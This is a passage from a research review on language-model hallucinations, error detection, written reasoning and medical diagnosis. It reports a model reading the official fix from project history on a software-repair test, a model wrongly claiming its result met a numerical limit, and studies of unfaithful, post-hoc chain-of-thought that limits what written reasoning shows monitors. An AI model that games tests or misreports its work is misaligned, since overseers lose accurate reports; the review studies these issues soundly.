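Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use a simpler test. They ask a model the same question in up to 30 wordings, with several instructions and sampling settings. If the model is wrong every time without expressing doubt, they call the error a confabulation. If it is ever right, they call the error a semantic illusion. If it is never right but sometimes expresses uncertainty, the error falls into a third category. Semantic illusions are named after a trick question that asks how many animals of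 each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", even though they know it was Noah's ark.

With instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of wrong answers were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% fell into the third category. When one instruction invited the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and the third category rose to 32%. So the models wouldn't stick to most of the consistent errors if they had another option.

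Kim and colleagues then tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two models. Among methods that use uncertainty, those based on hidden states detected the most confabulations, and those based on confidence stated in the model's output detected the most cases of expressed uncertainty. Methods that compare several answers corrected the most semantic illusions. These comparisons involve only a few methods of each type, and their error rates varied widely.

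The criterion for the semantic illusion category is also loose, because a question needs only one correct answer to qualify. The models answered the typical question in this category correctly on only 13% to 17% of the rewordings, depending on the model, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

Neither category matches a pathway. A model may consistently get a fact wrong because it never learned the fact or because of a strong false association, as in an associated hallucination. The first kind of error is much easier to detect from hidden states, so detection could work well on confabulations as a whole but poorly on the second kind.

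### Differences between subjects

*HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides errors into two types that sound close to errors of recall and inference. "Data-driven" errors come from faulty knowledge, and "reasoning-driven" errors come from failures while the model works out an answer. The paper's detector has a term for each type. The data-driven term had the stronger correlation on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages (0.84 against 0.39), and the reasoning-driven term had the stronger correlation on a set of maths problems (0.88 against 0.42).

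But 98% of the errors on the maths problems were reasoning errors, so the kind of error and the subject are almost impossible to separate. A score that merely responds to mathematical text might produce the same pattern.

Subject can matter even when the errors are of the same kind. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B prewritten answers to multiplication, history and counting questions. To create errors, they changed the number in the answer, for example by giving a wrong year for an event. They then compared three simple measures of the model's internal state. These are the AUROCs for the largest errors:

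| Measure | Maths | History | All three subjects together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score (how spread out the hidden states are) | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy (another measure of spread) | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Attention score (how much tokens attend to themselves) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The best measure for maths wasn't the best for history, and none worked well when the subjects were mixed. The scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so a single threshold couldn't pick out the errors.

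The researchers solved this by comparing each answer with copies in which the number was higher or lower by 1, 2 or 5. Each comparison stays within one question, so differences between subjects no longer matter. The measures then reached 0.89 to 0.96 on the mixture, even for the smallest errors. However, the model didn't make these mistakes itself, and its own may be harder to detect.

A detector may benefit from such differences without any information from inside the model. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) predicted LLaMA-3-8B's errors using a tiny text model given only the questions. Across six datasets, the text model's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. It scored highest on ParaRel, where LLaMA was right about most questions in some topics and wrong about most in others, so recognising the topic was often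 enough to predict an error.

A probe on LLaMA's hidden states scored 0.89 on the same questions. When Seo and colleagues tested it on topics absent from its training data, its score fell to 0.70, and the question-only predictor's score fell to 0.58. The probe's remaining advantage suggests that it used some information about LLaMA's knowledge, but much of its original success came from the questions. The score for a measure based on LLaMA's confidence when it had to answer in one word rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.73.

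### When difficulty explains the difference

Difficulty can make a pathway look informative when it adds nothing. Suppose researchers can perfectly identify how a model produced 1,000 answers. It used recall for 600 and got 90 wrong (15%). It used inference for 400 and got 130 wrong (32.5%). Inference seems more than twice as risky, until they separate the easy questions from the hard ones:

| Questions | Errors with recall | Errors with inference |
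|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 of 500 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Hard | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| All | 90 of 600 (15%) | 130 of 400 (32.5%) |

The two pathways have the same error rate within each difficulty level, easy or hard. Inference has a higher error rate overall only because the model used it mostly on hard questions. A detector that flags every answer produced by inference would have an AUROC of 0.62, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the pathway itself helps predict errors. Flagging every hard question would give 0.71, and adding the pathway to that detector wouldn't improve it.

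Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, had five models answer competition maths and advanced science questions many times each. They measured certainty as the gap between the scores of the most probable and twentieth most probable next tokens, averaged over the whole response. This measure predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.80, which fell to 0.58 when they compared right and wrong answers to the same question. In a large test, most pairs of right and wrong answers come from different questions, so the overall AUROC mostly measures how well certainty separates hard questions from easy ones.

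That ability is still useful for deciding which answers to check. It doesn't help much with choosing between two answers to the same question, or with determining whether the model's pathway caused the error.

### What a sound test must hold fixed

To test whether knowing the pathway improves the forecast, researchers would first build a detector that predicts errors from the question's difficulty, its topic and the model's confidence. They would then add the pathway as an input and check whether the detector's predictions improved on new questions.

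Kirin (2026) ran a similar test in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using hidden states instead of a pathway. The model had 2.6 billion parameters and passed each token through its layers four times. A probe used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's written reasoning on logic puzzles, before it had stated an answer, to predict whether the answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the model's confidence in its tokens.

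Kirin then tested 1,164 more questions and gave the comparison detector simple facts about each question as well as the model's confidence. The detector now did about as well as the probe. Adding the hidden states improved the AUROC by about 0.05, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no real improvement.

Difficulty explained only part of the probe's success. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, although there were only 73 such pairs. A language model trained to make the same prediction from the visible text did about as well, so the probe may not have needed hidden information. The same-question comparison was inconclusive on GSM8K and on another version of the model.

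A pathway might predict errors only because it indicates that the model is unsure, so tests should control for confidence, which is easier to measure. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) show in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* that hidden states can contain information that confidence doesn't. They asked Gemma 3 27B to check its own answers to trivia questions, and it accepted 68% of the wrong ones. Hidden states just after each answer predicted which wrong answers the model would reject. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best prediction from its stated confidence and token probabilities. Both scores are for predicting whether the model would reject its answer, though, not whether the answer was right.

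Holding difficulty fixed can also hide the effect researchers are looking for. A question may be hard because the model has to chain facts, so if they rate difficulty by how often that model fails, the rating will already include the effect of chaining. That doesn't matter for a forecast, since the useful information is still in the rating. To learn whether inference causes errors, researchers would need other measures of difficulty, such as whether the model knows each fact separately.

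Comparing answers to the same question would avoid many of these problems, but repeated sampling isn't enough when the model doesn't write out its reasoning. Given the same prompt, the model does the same computation up to the first token of its answer. Two samples can start with different tokens only because the sampling program picked differently from the same probabilities, so the pathway can't explain why one was right.

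Rewording the question, as Kim and colleagues do, could avoid this problem. Researchers could collect questions that a model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others. For each wording, they could measure how much the answer depends on the direct association and on the bridge entity, then test whether this predicts which wordings the model gets wrong. The topic and the required facts would stay the same, and they could compare wordings on which the model was equally confident.

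## Does writing out the reasoning remove the errors?

Writing out the reasoning corrects many of the errors that language models make when they combine facts without writing out the steps, but it helps much less when the model lacks the necessary information. It can also introduce new errors, and the written steps don't reliably show how the model reached its answer.

### Errors that written steps correct

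Once a model has written "The Great Barrier Reef is in Australia", every layer can use the bridge entity, and the model only has to recall Australia's capital. Written steps should therefore help when a model finds the bridge entity too late or can't look up the next fact.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two of these facts when they had to answer immediately, but did well when they could write out the steps. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tries to separate failures to combine facts from unreliable knowledge of the facts. It reports that written reasoning made failures to combine facts three to five times rarer.

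Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared eight models at different settings. These are the scores for one of them, GPT-5.6-sol:

| Test | None | Low | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 55% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 82% | 91% | 92% | 93% |
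| Command-line tasks | 66% | 76% | 85% | 82% |

On maths and science, most of the improvement came from raising the reasoning setting from "none" to "low". The "none" setting turns off only the separate reasoning stage, and a model can still write steps in its answer, so these figures may understate how much written reasoning helps.

Much more reasoning effort can improve results on harder tasks. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 33.3 at low effort to 51.8 at extra high, and GPT-6.1 Sol's roughly doubled, from 24.6 to 49.5.

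### Where more effort doesn't help

If a model already gets nearly everything right, extra reasoning has little to correct. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. The highest reasoning effort setting raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 95.0% to 95.6% and GPT-5 Nano's from 77.0% to 84.3%.

Reasoning also can't supply evidence that the model hasn't picked up. On the visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), increasing GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to extra high multiplied the cost almost a hundredfold but raised accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, far below human accuracy. The models had enough reasoning steps but failed to extract the right details from the image.

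Some apparent gains from reasoning can come from looking up the answer. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, models had to repair software, but the project's history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low reasoning effort and 75% at extra high. With the history available, its success rate rose from 61% at low effort to 77% at extra high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate was 59% at both settings. With only 44 tasks, the test could have missed a modest benefit from reasoning, but much of the original gain probably came from reading the official fix.

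Models can also fail questions at higher effort that they solved at lower effort. When Sun and colleagues raised the model Inkling from low to medium effort on the science questions, it solved 16 more overall but failed all four attempts at five it had solved at low effort. Overthinking could explain these failures, but so could the normal variation between runs. In a separate test with four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce.

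A better method was to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only when a check showed that the answer was wrong. This matched or beat always using the highest effort, for every model and test. Part of the advantage must come from having a second attempt, and the method needs a reliable check. When models chose their own effort level from the task description, they did not consistently beat random allocation, so they apparently couldn't predict well which tasks would need more reasoning.

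A model's own checks aren't always reliable. On one command-line task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its result met a numerical limit, but the result failed the test's check of that limit. The low-effort run had passed.

Even a high score may depend on wording. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 logic problems about which things are in front of or behind others, each worded in two equivalent ways. At high effort, the model was nearly perfect on both versions of most problems. On the longest problems, it got 94% right in the original wording but only 65% in the other.

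### Memorised phrases inside the reasoning

Written steps can still rely on recall, so a familiar phrase can cause a mistake in the middle of a calculation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, developed a method called STIM to find such mistakes. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 because its training text is public and searchable.

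For each token the model writes, STIM takes the 20 most probable candidates and counts how often each follows the preceding words in the training text. It then compares the two rankings:

local memorisation score = rank correlation between the candidates' probabilities and their frequencies in training

Suppose there are only four candidates. The model ranks them 5, 4, 6, 3, and the training text ranks them 5, 6, 4, 3. Only 4 and 6 are swapped, so the correlation is 0.8. A correlation near 1 means that the model's ranking closely follows what usually comes next in the training text.

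In one example, the model miscounted how often a fruit appeared in a list. It wrote "appearing 5 times", and the wrong "5" had a local score of 0.81. STIM also calculates two similar scores, one using influential words from the question and the other using influential words from the model's earlier output, then takes the highest of the three.

To test the method, the researchers took steps that a separate model had identified as wrong and had GPT-4o mark the wrong tokens. The table shows how often at least one of those tokens was among the highest-scoring ones:

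| Tokens checked | STIM, all tasks | Random choice, all tasks | STIM, maths word problems | Random choice, maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 29% | 13% | 41% | 13% |
| Top three | 57% | 38% | 67% | 35% |

STIM therefore helps locate the error in a step already known to be wrong, but a high score doesn't show that a step is wrong. On ordinary problems, memorised patterns usually helped, and correct steps tended to have higher memorisation scores than incorrect ones. When the researchers made the problems unusual, for example by writing the numbers in base 2, the memorised patterns no longer fitted and led to errors, so incorrect steps tended to have the higher scores.

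Li and colleagues also attribute up to 67% of wrong tokens to local memorisation, because the local score was the highest of the three for those tokens. One score has to be highest even if all three are low, so the figure doesn't show that memorisation caused two-thirds of the errors.

### Too many steps

Other failures concern the chain as a whole. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, gave six models questions that required combining several supplied documents. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. People then compared the written steps in 1,080 answers with the steps each question needed. Apart from fully correct chains, they used six categories:

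| Number of steps | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Correct | Some steps use the wrong document, person or relation |
| Too few | The steps are correct, but some are missing |
| Too few | Some steps are missing and others are wrong |
| Too many | The model completes the chain, then adds irrelevant steps |
| Too many | Irrelevant steps come before or between the necessary ones |
| Any | The model misunderstands the question |

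Taking too many steps was the most common failure. On the easiest set of questions, most models followed exactly the right steps about 80% of the time. On the hardest set, MuSiQue, the larger models did so 45–65% of the time.

The annotators separately labeled answers as overthinking if they contained unnecessary details or repeated the same check. They gave this label to 19–41% of answers on the easiest set, depending on the model, and 37–62% on MuSiQue.

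Longer chains were especially difficult. The smallest Llama-based model followed the right steps on 53% of two-step questions, 16% of three-step questions and 9% of four-step questions. On four-step questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took irrelevant steps before or between the necessary ones 45% of the time. The four-step figures match 1 and 5 out of 11 questions, so they are probably very rough.

Yadav and colleagues call overthinking a driver of wrong answers, but they show only that the two often occur together. A model may keep searching because it can't find the answer, just as doctors tend to spend longer on cases they misdiagnose. Irrelevant steps early in the chain were more often followed by a wrong answer than irrelevant steps at the end, but we would expect this whether the early steps cause errors or are a sign of confusion.

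### When written steps lower accuracy

Li and colleagues' experiment includes a striking case in which the same model did much worse when it wrote out its reasoning:

| Task | Immediate answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a formula | 33% | 90% |
| Counting items in a list | 41% | 43% |
| Capitalising a book title | 88% | 27% |
| Capitalising a title in an unusual way | 48% | 53% |

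The model had probably seen many of the book titles in training, so it could recall how to capitalise them. Working through the words one at a time meant replacing accurate recall with a procedure it carried out badly. When the task called for unusual capitalisation, recall was less useful and writing out the steps no longer made the results worse. The best method therefore depended on whether the model had stored a suitable answer.

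*Reasoning on a Spectrum* (Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a weaker version of this trade-off in models trained to prefer quick or deliberate answers. The 2,000 training questions, such as whether someone expects to do well in an interview, each came with an intuitive answer and an analytical one of about the same length. On one set of simple arithmetic problems, the deliberate version of Llama 3 8B got 90% right, compared with 82% for the original model and 81% for the quick version. On a set of yes-or-no common-sense questions, the deliberate version got 61% right, while the original and the quick version both got 68%.

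Quick training barely improved common sense, and most of the gap arose because deliberate training made it worse. A different training method nearly eliminated that loss. The deliberate models also used more hedging words and assigned lower probabilities to their tokens, which may have hurt their performance when the answer had to be yes or no. Both versions could write explanations, so the experiment compares answering styles rather than recall with inference.

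Asking for step-by-step reasoning can lower scores on practical tasks such as understanding clinical text. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks using material such as health records and online consultations. The tasks included classifying diseases, extracting information and answering questions. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, 82 of the models scored lower. Weaker models generally lost more, but GPT-4o also lost 3.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6.

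The losses grew with the length of the reasoning. GPT-4o's rose from roughly 5% on the items with the shortest reasoning to 15% on those with the longest. The greater difficulty of items with longer reasoning doesn't fully explain this, because the researchers compared both kinds of answer on the same items. The losses were smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the original text, which suggests that models went wrong partly by straying from that text.

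Some of the decline could come from formatting, because many tasks required exact labels or structured lists, and a model that writes a long explanation may be less likely to produce them correctly. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models declined less, so the result may not carry over to the best current ones.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gives another reason not to generalise too far. It describes tasks designed to find when longer reasoning makes models less accurate. Longer reasoning reduced accuracy on some of these tasks, but not on standard arithmetic tests.

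In 2026 models, more reasoning effort still sometimes lowers scores, but the losses are mostly small. On Argo-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 26.9 at medium effort to 26.2 at high, and Qwen 3.8 Max fell from 26.3 to 24.4. Grok 4.3 lost 0.2 points on word meanings. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), which tests words whose meaning depends on context, reports three cases where more effort lowered accuracy, including one in Claude Opus 4.6. But in the same study, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at extra high effort.

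Reasoning can also change what influences a model without making it more or less accurate. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), six models bought groceries from a simulated online shop, choosing between two products for each of six items. When the shop had preselected one product, models without reasoning chose it 92% of the time and models with high reasoning 86%. When the shop labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction, the rates were 96% and 98%. The design ensured a rate of about 50% without either nudge.

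Reasoning made the models slightly less likely to accept a default and slightly more likely to follow other customers. These changes were small compared with the effects of the nudges, and they varied between models. Choosing the better-rated product also isn't clearly a mistake. High reasoning raised the same six models' accuracy on a letter-counting test from 80.3% to 99.3%, but it didn't make them resistant to the nudges.

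### Reasons written after the answer

Written steps can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, partly because the model can settle on an answer first and then write reasons for it.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes probes that could predict a model's final answer from its hidden states before it wrote any reasoning. Pushing the hidden states in the direction the probes had found changed the model's answer. When the model was steered towards a wrong answer, its reasoning sometimes gave false claims that supported the answer and sometimes gave true claims that didn't. Often the claims were false and didn't support the answer.

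Written reasoning is unlikely to correct an error if the model has already settled on the answer and uses the steps to justify it. But predicting an answer early doesn't prove that the model has settled on it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe that seems to detect the final answer may be detecting whatever the model is about to write next. The steering experiment is stronger evidence of an early decision because it changed the answer.

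Other studies disagree about when the answer becomes readable. In one that the same paper reviews, precise answers appeared only one or two steps before the end. In another, the model committed to its answer abruptly during the reasoning. The task may explain some of the difference. A model can lean towards yes or no before writing anything, but it probably can't compute the result of a long calculation that early. A third study could recover the correct solution from hidden states even when the written reasoning had failed, so in those cases the hidden states contained a better answer than the written steps did.

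In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect mismatches between a model's computation and the steps it writes. For each sentence Llama 3.1 8B wrote, they selected tokens that the model was uncertain about and that would change the following text if replaced. They built an attribution graph for those tokens and compressed it into a list of numbers. To represent the written text, they averaged the model's hidden states over the sentence.

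This gave them two versions of each chain of reasoning, one from the attribution graphs and one from the hidden states. In each version, they linked every sentence to the next and to later sentences with similar representations. They then calculated the distance between the two versions, which the detector learned to make small for faithful reasoning and large for unfaithful reasoning.

Across four sets of questions, it classified 69–78% of the examples correctly, compared with 53–74% for a language model that judged only the text. The type of mismatch also varied with the kind of unfaithful reasoning. When the model seemed to justify an answer it had already chosen, individual sentences tended to differ from their attribution graphs. When the steps didn't really lead to the answer, the links between sentences differed more.

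These results are promising, but the detector may not measure unfaithfulness itself. Human annotators labelled examples as unfaithful based on signs they could observe, so the labels don't come from the model's actual computation. The representation of the text also comes from hidden states, which are part of that computation. Detectors trained on other subjects transferred poorly to maths.

Even a perfect detector of unfaithful reasoning would flag some correct answers and miss some errors. A model could recall "Canberra" directly, write a convincing explanation that includes Australia as a step it never used, and still be right. It could also follow every step it wrote and get the wrong answer because one of its facts was false.

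## Do the clinical findings carry over to language models?

Some of the clinical findings carry over. Training on patient cases makes models better at diagnosis, much as experience helps doctors, and teaching a model to doubt its first answer does little to reduce the mistakes it makes on its own. But writing out the reasoning often helps a model diagnose, whereas extra time has rarely helped doctors. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model's wrong diagnoses come mainly from direct associations or from chains of inference across a large set of cases. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, found remarkably few studies of how medical models reason, as opposed to how accurate they are.

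### Two routes to a diagnosis

Tan, Xue and colleagues (*Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, 2026) drew attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, as it diagnosed patients from their symptoms. In a diabetes case, the model reached the correct diagnosis mostly through direct links from the symptoms to the disease. The graph also contained chains through intermediate medical concepts, but only some of these chains were sound.

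In another case, a patient with HIV had fever, weight loss and thrush, a yeast infection common in people with weak immune systems. Direct links ran from these symptoms to HIV. A separate chain ran from fever to flu, then pneumococcal infection, then tuberculosis. That chain is false because a different bacterium causes tuberculosis. The model gave the false chain more weight than the direct links and got the diagnosis wrong.

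If direct association is a model's version of Type 1 thinking, this result is the opposite of what the bias account of medical error would predict. Direct association favored the right answer, but the stepwise route outweighed it. However, the stepwise route may not have been inference. Flu, pneumococcal infection and tuberculosis can all affect the lungs, and medical texts often mention them together, so the route could be a string of associations. An arrow in an attribution graph means that one feature raised another, which doesn't show that the model represented one disease as the cause of the next.

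Tan and colleagues then trained the model's MLP blocks on about 24,000 medical questions and left its attention unchanged. The model diagnosed the HIV case correctly, and its main path now ran from viruses and pathogens to opportunistic infections (which take hold when immunity is weak), then to immune deficiency and HIV.

The overall improvement was much smaller. Accuracy on a set of uncommon patient cases rose from 50.8% to 52.3%, so whatever the training did for the model's reasoning about HIV, it changed few results elsewhere.

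Tan and colleagues also report that the trained model used more "correct reasoning" features and fewer "wrong reasoning" ones. They labelled these features by hand, using graphs from ten selected cases, and don't report who labelled them or whether those people knew the right diagnosis. Physicians see more biases in a case when they think the diagnosis was wrong, and hindsight could affect people judging a graph in the same way. For example, a path to tuberculosis looks worse once you know that the patient had HIV. Labellers could avoid some of this bias by judging each link separately, without seeing the final diagnosis or knowing which version of the model produced the graph.

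*ADAG* (2026) presents a program that could automate part of the work by grouping and describing the features in an attribution graph. Its test cases include the Dallas question. But someone would still have to judge whether a link between two diseases is medically sound.

The original transcoders almost completely failed to reproduce the trained model's predictions, so Tan and colleagues adapted them using the same medical data. Some of the increase in medical features may therefore come from the adapted transcoders rather than the model. The researchers also report no experiments that suppressed either path in the HIV case, so we don't know whether the false chain caused the error.

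Anthropic's researchers ran such an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Queloz and Beckmann (2026) discuss it in detail in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache, nausea, pain in the upper right abdomen and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check for, Claude suggested visual disturbances, with protein in the urine as its second choice. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned.

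In the graph, the woman's symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for its other signs. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, the other diagnosis the model had represented. So the model was using preeclampsia as a bridge entity, like Texas in the Dallas question.

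This was a textbook case that the model got right. The researchers also tried a less clear case, a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, and couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the possible heart conditions. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that a graph like the one for preeclampsia can justify trust only in that type of diagnosis, in that type of case.

In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) studied much larger models at a coarser level. They used four methods, including removing one layer at a time, to find which layers handle different kinds of medical knowledge. In Llama 3.3 70B, symptoms mapped to layers 0–9 and 15–40, and diseases to layers 0–5 or possibly 27–37. These ranges overlap too much to show whether the model identifies a disease before using it. The maps could help researchers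 decide where to look for a bridge entity, but they can't distinguish a direct association from a chain of inferences.

### Knowledge questions and reasoning questions

Medical exams mix questions that test a single fact with questions that need several steps of reasoning. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to separate the two kinds across 11 question sets. It classified only 32.8% of the questions as requiring reasoning.

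One knowledge question asks which element causes a form of poisoning in livestock. One reasoning question describes a mechanic who became short of breath while repairing a tractor. He is sweating and wheezing and has small pupils, and the question asks for the best treatment. A doctor would probably recognise pesticide poisoning and then recall the antidote, so the question has the same two-step form as the Dallas question.

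These are the accuracy scores for some of the models:

| Model | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked to reason step by step | 56.9% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% |

Every model did worse on the reasoning questions, but these also give a model more chances to fail, so the gap doesn't show that inference is the weaker pathway. A model may even associate the mechanic's symptoms directly with the antidote. The division between recall and reasoning questions is also rough. The classifier matched the expert labels 81% of the time, and a simple rule based on the question's word count matched them 72% of the time.

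Writing out its reasoning raised Llama's score by 8.5 percentage points on knowledge questions but only 4.7 on reasoning questions. If the model had mainly been failing to work through the steps, we would expect the reasoning questions to gain more. Writing may also help a model recall a fact, perhaps because related facts in its own text make the right one easier to retrieve.

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar contrast inside models. The researchers measured how widely attention was spread over a question and how many values in the hidden state were close to zero, and found systematic differences between knowledge tasks and reasoning tasks. But in their closest comparison, all the biomedical questions were knowledge tasks, while the reasoning questions came from maths and logic, so the differences could reflect the subject rather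 than the type of task. The researchers make no causal claims about these differences.

High scores can also come from shortcuts. *MedQA-MM* (2026) warns that models can answer some questions about medical images from the wording or the answer options, without using the image as intended. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) tested CaBot, a diagnostic system that searches the medical literature, on referral letters for 72 patients whose doctors had been unable to diagnose them. CaBot named the right broad category of disease in 69% of all cases, but in 38% of the 26 cases where the letter didn't mention the diagnosis. Those cases may also have been harder, but part of the overall score probably came from picking out a diagnosis that a doctor had already written down.

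### Textbooks and patients

The knowledge account predicts that experience reduces doctors' errors. The nearest equivalent for a model is more medical training, and Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?*, compared two kinds. They trained copies of Qwen2.5 7B on the same amount of text, drawn either from textbook-style material or from patient cases:

| Test | Before training | Textbook material | Patient cases |
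|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the symptoms of a named disease | 53% | 65% | 58% |
| Diagnosing from typical symptoms | 27% | 30% | 35% |
| Diagnosing from atypical symptoms | 18% | 24% | 28% |
| Finding the main diagnosis in hospital records | 72% | 76% | 83% |

Both kinds of training helped on every test, but training on patient cases helped more with diagnosis, even when the symptoms were atypical. This suggests that the cases did more than strengthen the model's associations with textbook presentations, because that alone should have left its accuracy on atypical presentations unchanged or lowered it.

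The advantage of patient cases over textbook material is less certain. The scores for typical and atypical symptoms are consistent with a test of 205 cases, so the differences would be only about ten and eight cases. The gap on hospital records is larger, but some of the patient cases used in training came from the same hospital database as the test, so the model may have scored higher because it had been trained on the same format. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern on hospital records. Textbook training left its score almost unchanged (56% before, 55% after), while patient cases raised it to 72%.

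Strong associations can make a model's mistakes harder to detect, even when it makes fewer of them. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether medical training has this effect.

### Giving a reason before the diagnosis

In *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on cases that unfold in stages, from the patient's history through the physical examination to test results. At each stage, the model listed the disorders it suspected, either straight away or after giving a reason. The lists were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of listed disorders that were correct with the share of correct disorders that the model listed.

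| Model | Diagnosis only | Reason first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The test had only 305 questions, and the 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.05 on either side of each score. Qwen2.5-32B is the only model in the table whose two intervals don't overlap. All of these models now have successors.

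The first three models in the table answer directly unless told otherwise, so their results roughly compare an immediate answer with a reasoned one. The other four ran in a mode that writes out reasoning before answering, so asking for a reason only added an explanation to reasoning they had already done. The drop for o3-mini came entirely at the first stage, where it had the least information. Choi and colleagues suggest overthinking as a possible cause, but a change this small could be due to chance.

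The scoring was strict about detail. If the reference answer at an early stage was "respiratory disorder", a model lost points for suggesting a specific lung disease. The physicians who wrote or checked the reference answers worked from complete exam questions, so they may well have known how each case ended. That could have made their early impressions better than those of any doctor who had only the early information.

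Still, models have gained more from step-by-step reasoning than doctors have from being told to be careful, which has made almost no difference. Reasoning this way raised Llama's overall accuracy in Thapa and colleagues' test from 44.4% to 51.6%. But it lowered most models' scores in a large study of medical tasks such as extracting information from health records.

New information can help more than extra reasoning about the same facts. Buckley and colleagues gave 377 difficult cases to o3 and GPT-4o, one piece at a time. Between the first and fifth pieces, accuracy rose by 28 percentage points for o3 and 15 for GPT-4o. This fits Croskerry's objection to written-case experiments, that doctors in a clinic can use extra time to gather more information. But the models received each finding automatically, so the test doesn't show whether they would have asked for it.

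### Correcting a wrong first impression

Doctors who receive a wrong suggestion often accept it. Thapa and colleagues tested something similar in language models by starting the model's response with a wrong answer, an admission of doubt and a promise to think more. Llama's accuracy fell from 44.4% to 29.3%. On the reasoning questions, it fell by almost half, from 36.0% to 18.7%.

Medical training didn't always protect models against a planted wrong answer. A version of Llama trained on worked medical reasoning scored 50.4% normally but only 24.4% after a planted wrong answer, worse than the original Llama. Planted answers affected stronger models much less. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 71.7% to 68.0%, and o4-mini's score barely changed.

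Thapa and colleagues then tried to teach models to recover from planted wrong answers by adding them to about a quarter of the examples in a medical training set. A Llama model trained on the set without these additions had 45.3% accuracy after a planted answer, and training with them raised this to 53.8%. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose only from 56.1% to 56.6%. The training helped the model reject planted errors but did little to reduce the errors it made unaided. Training doctors to spot biases has had a similar problem, since its clearest success came on cases designed around the same errors as the training.

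Giving the original Llama two solved questions similar to the one it had to answer helped more, raising its accuracy from 44.4% to between 51% and 53%. This gain is consistent with the knowledge account, but the examples included worked reasoning as well as facts, and asking Llama to reason step by step without any examples helped about as much.

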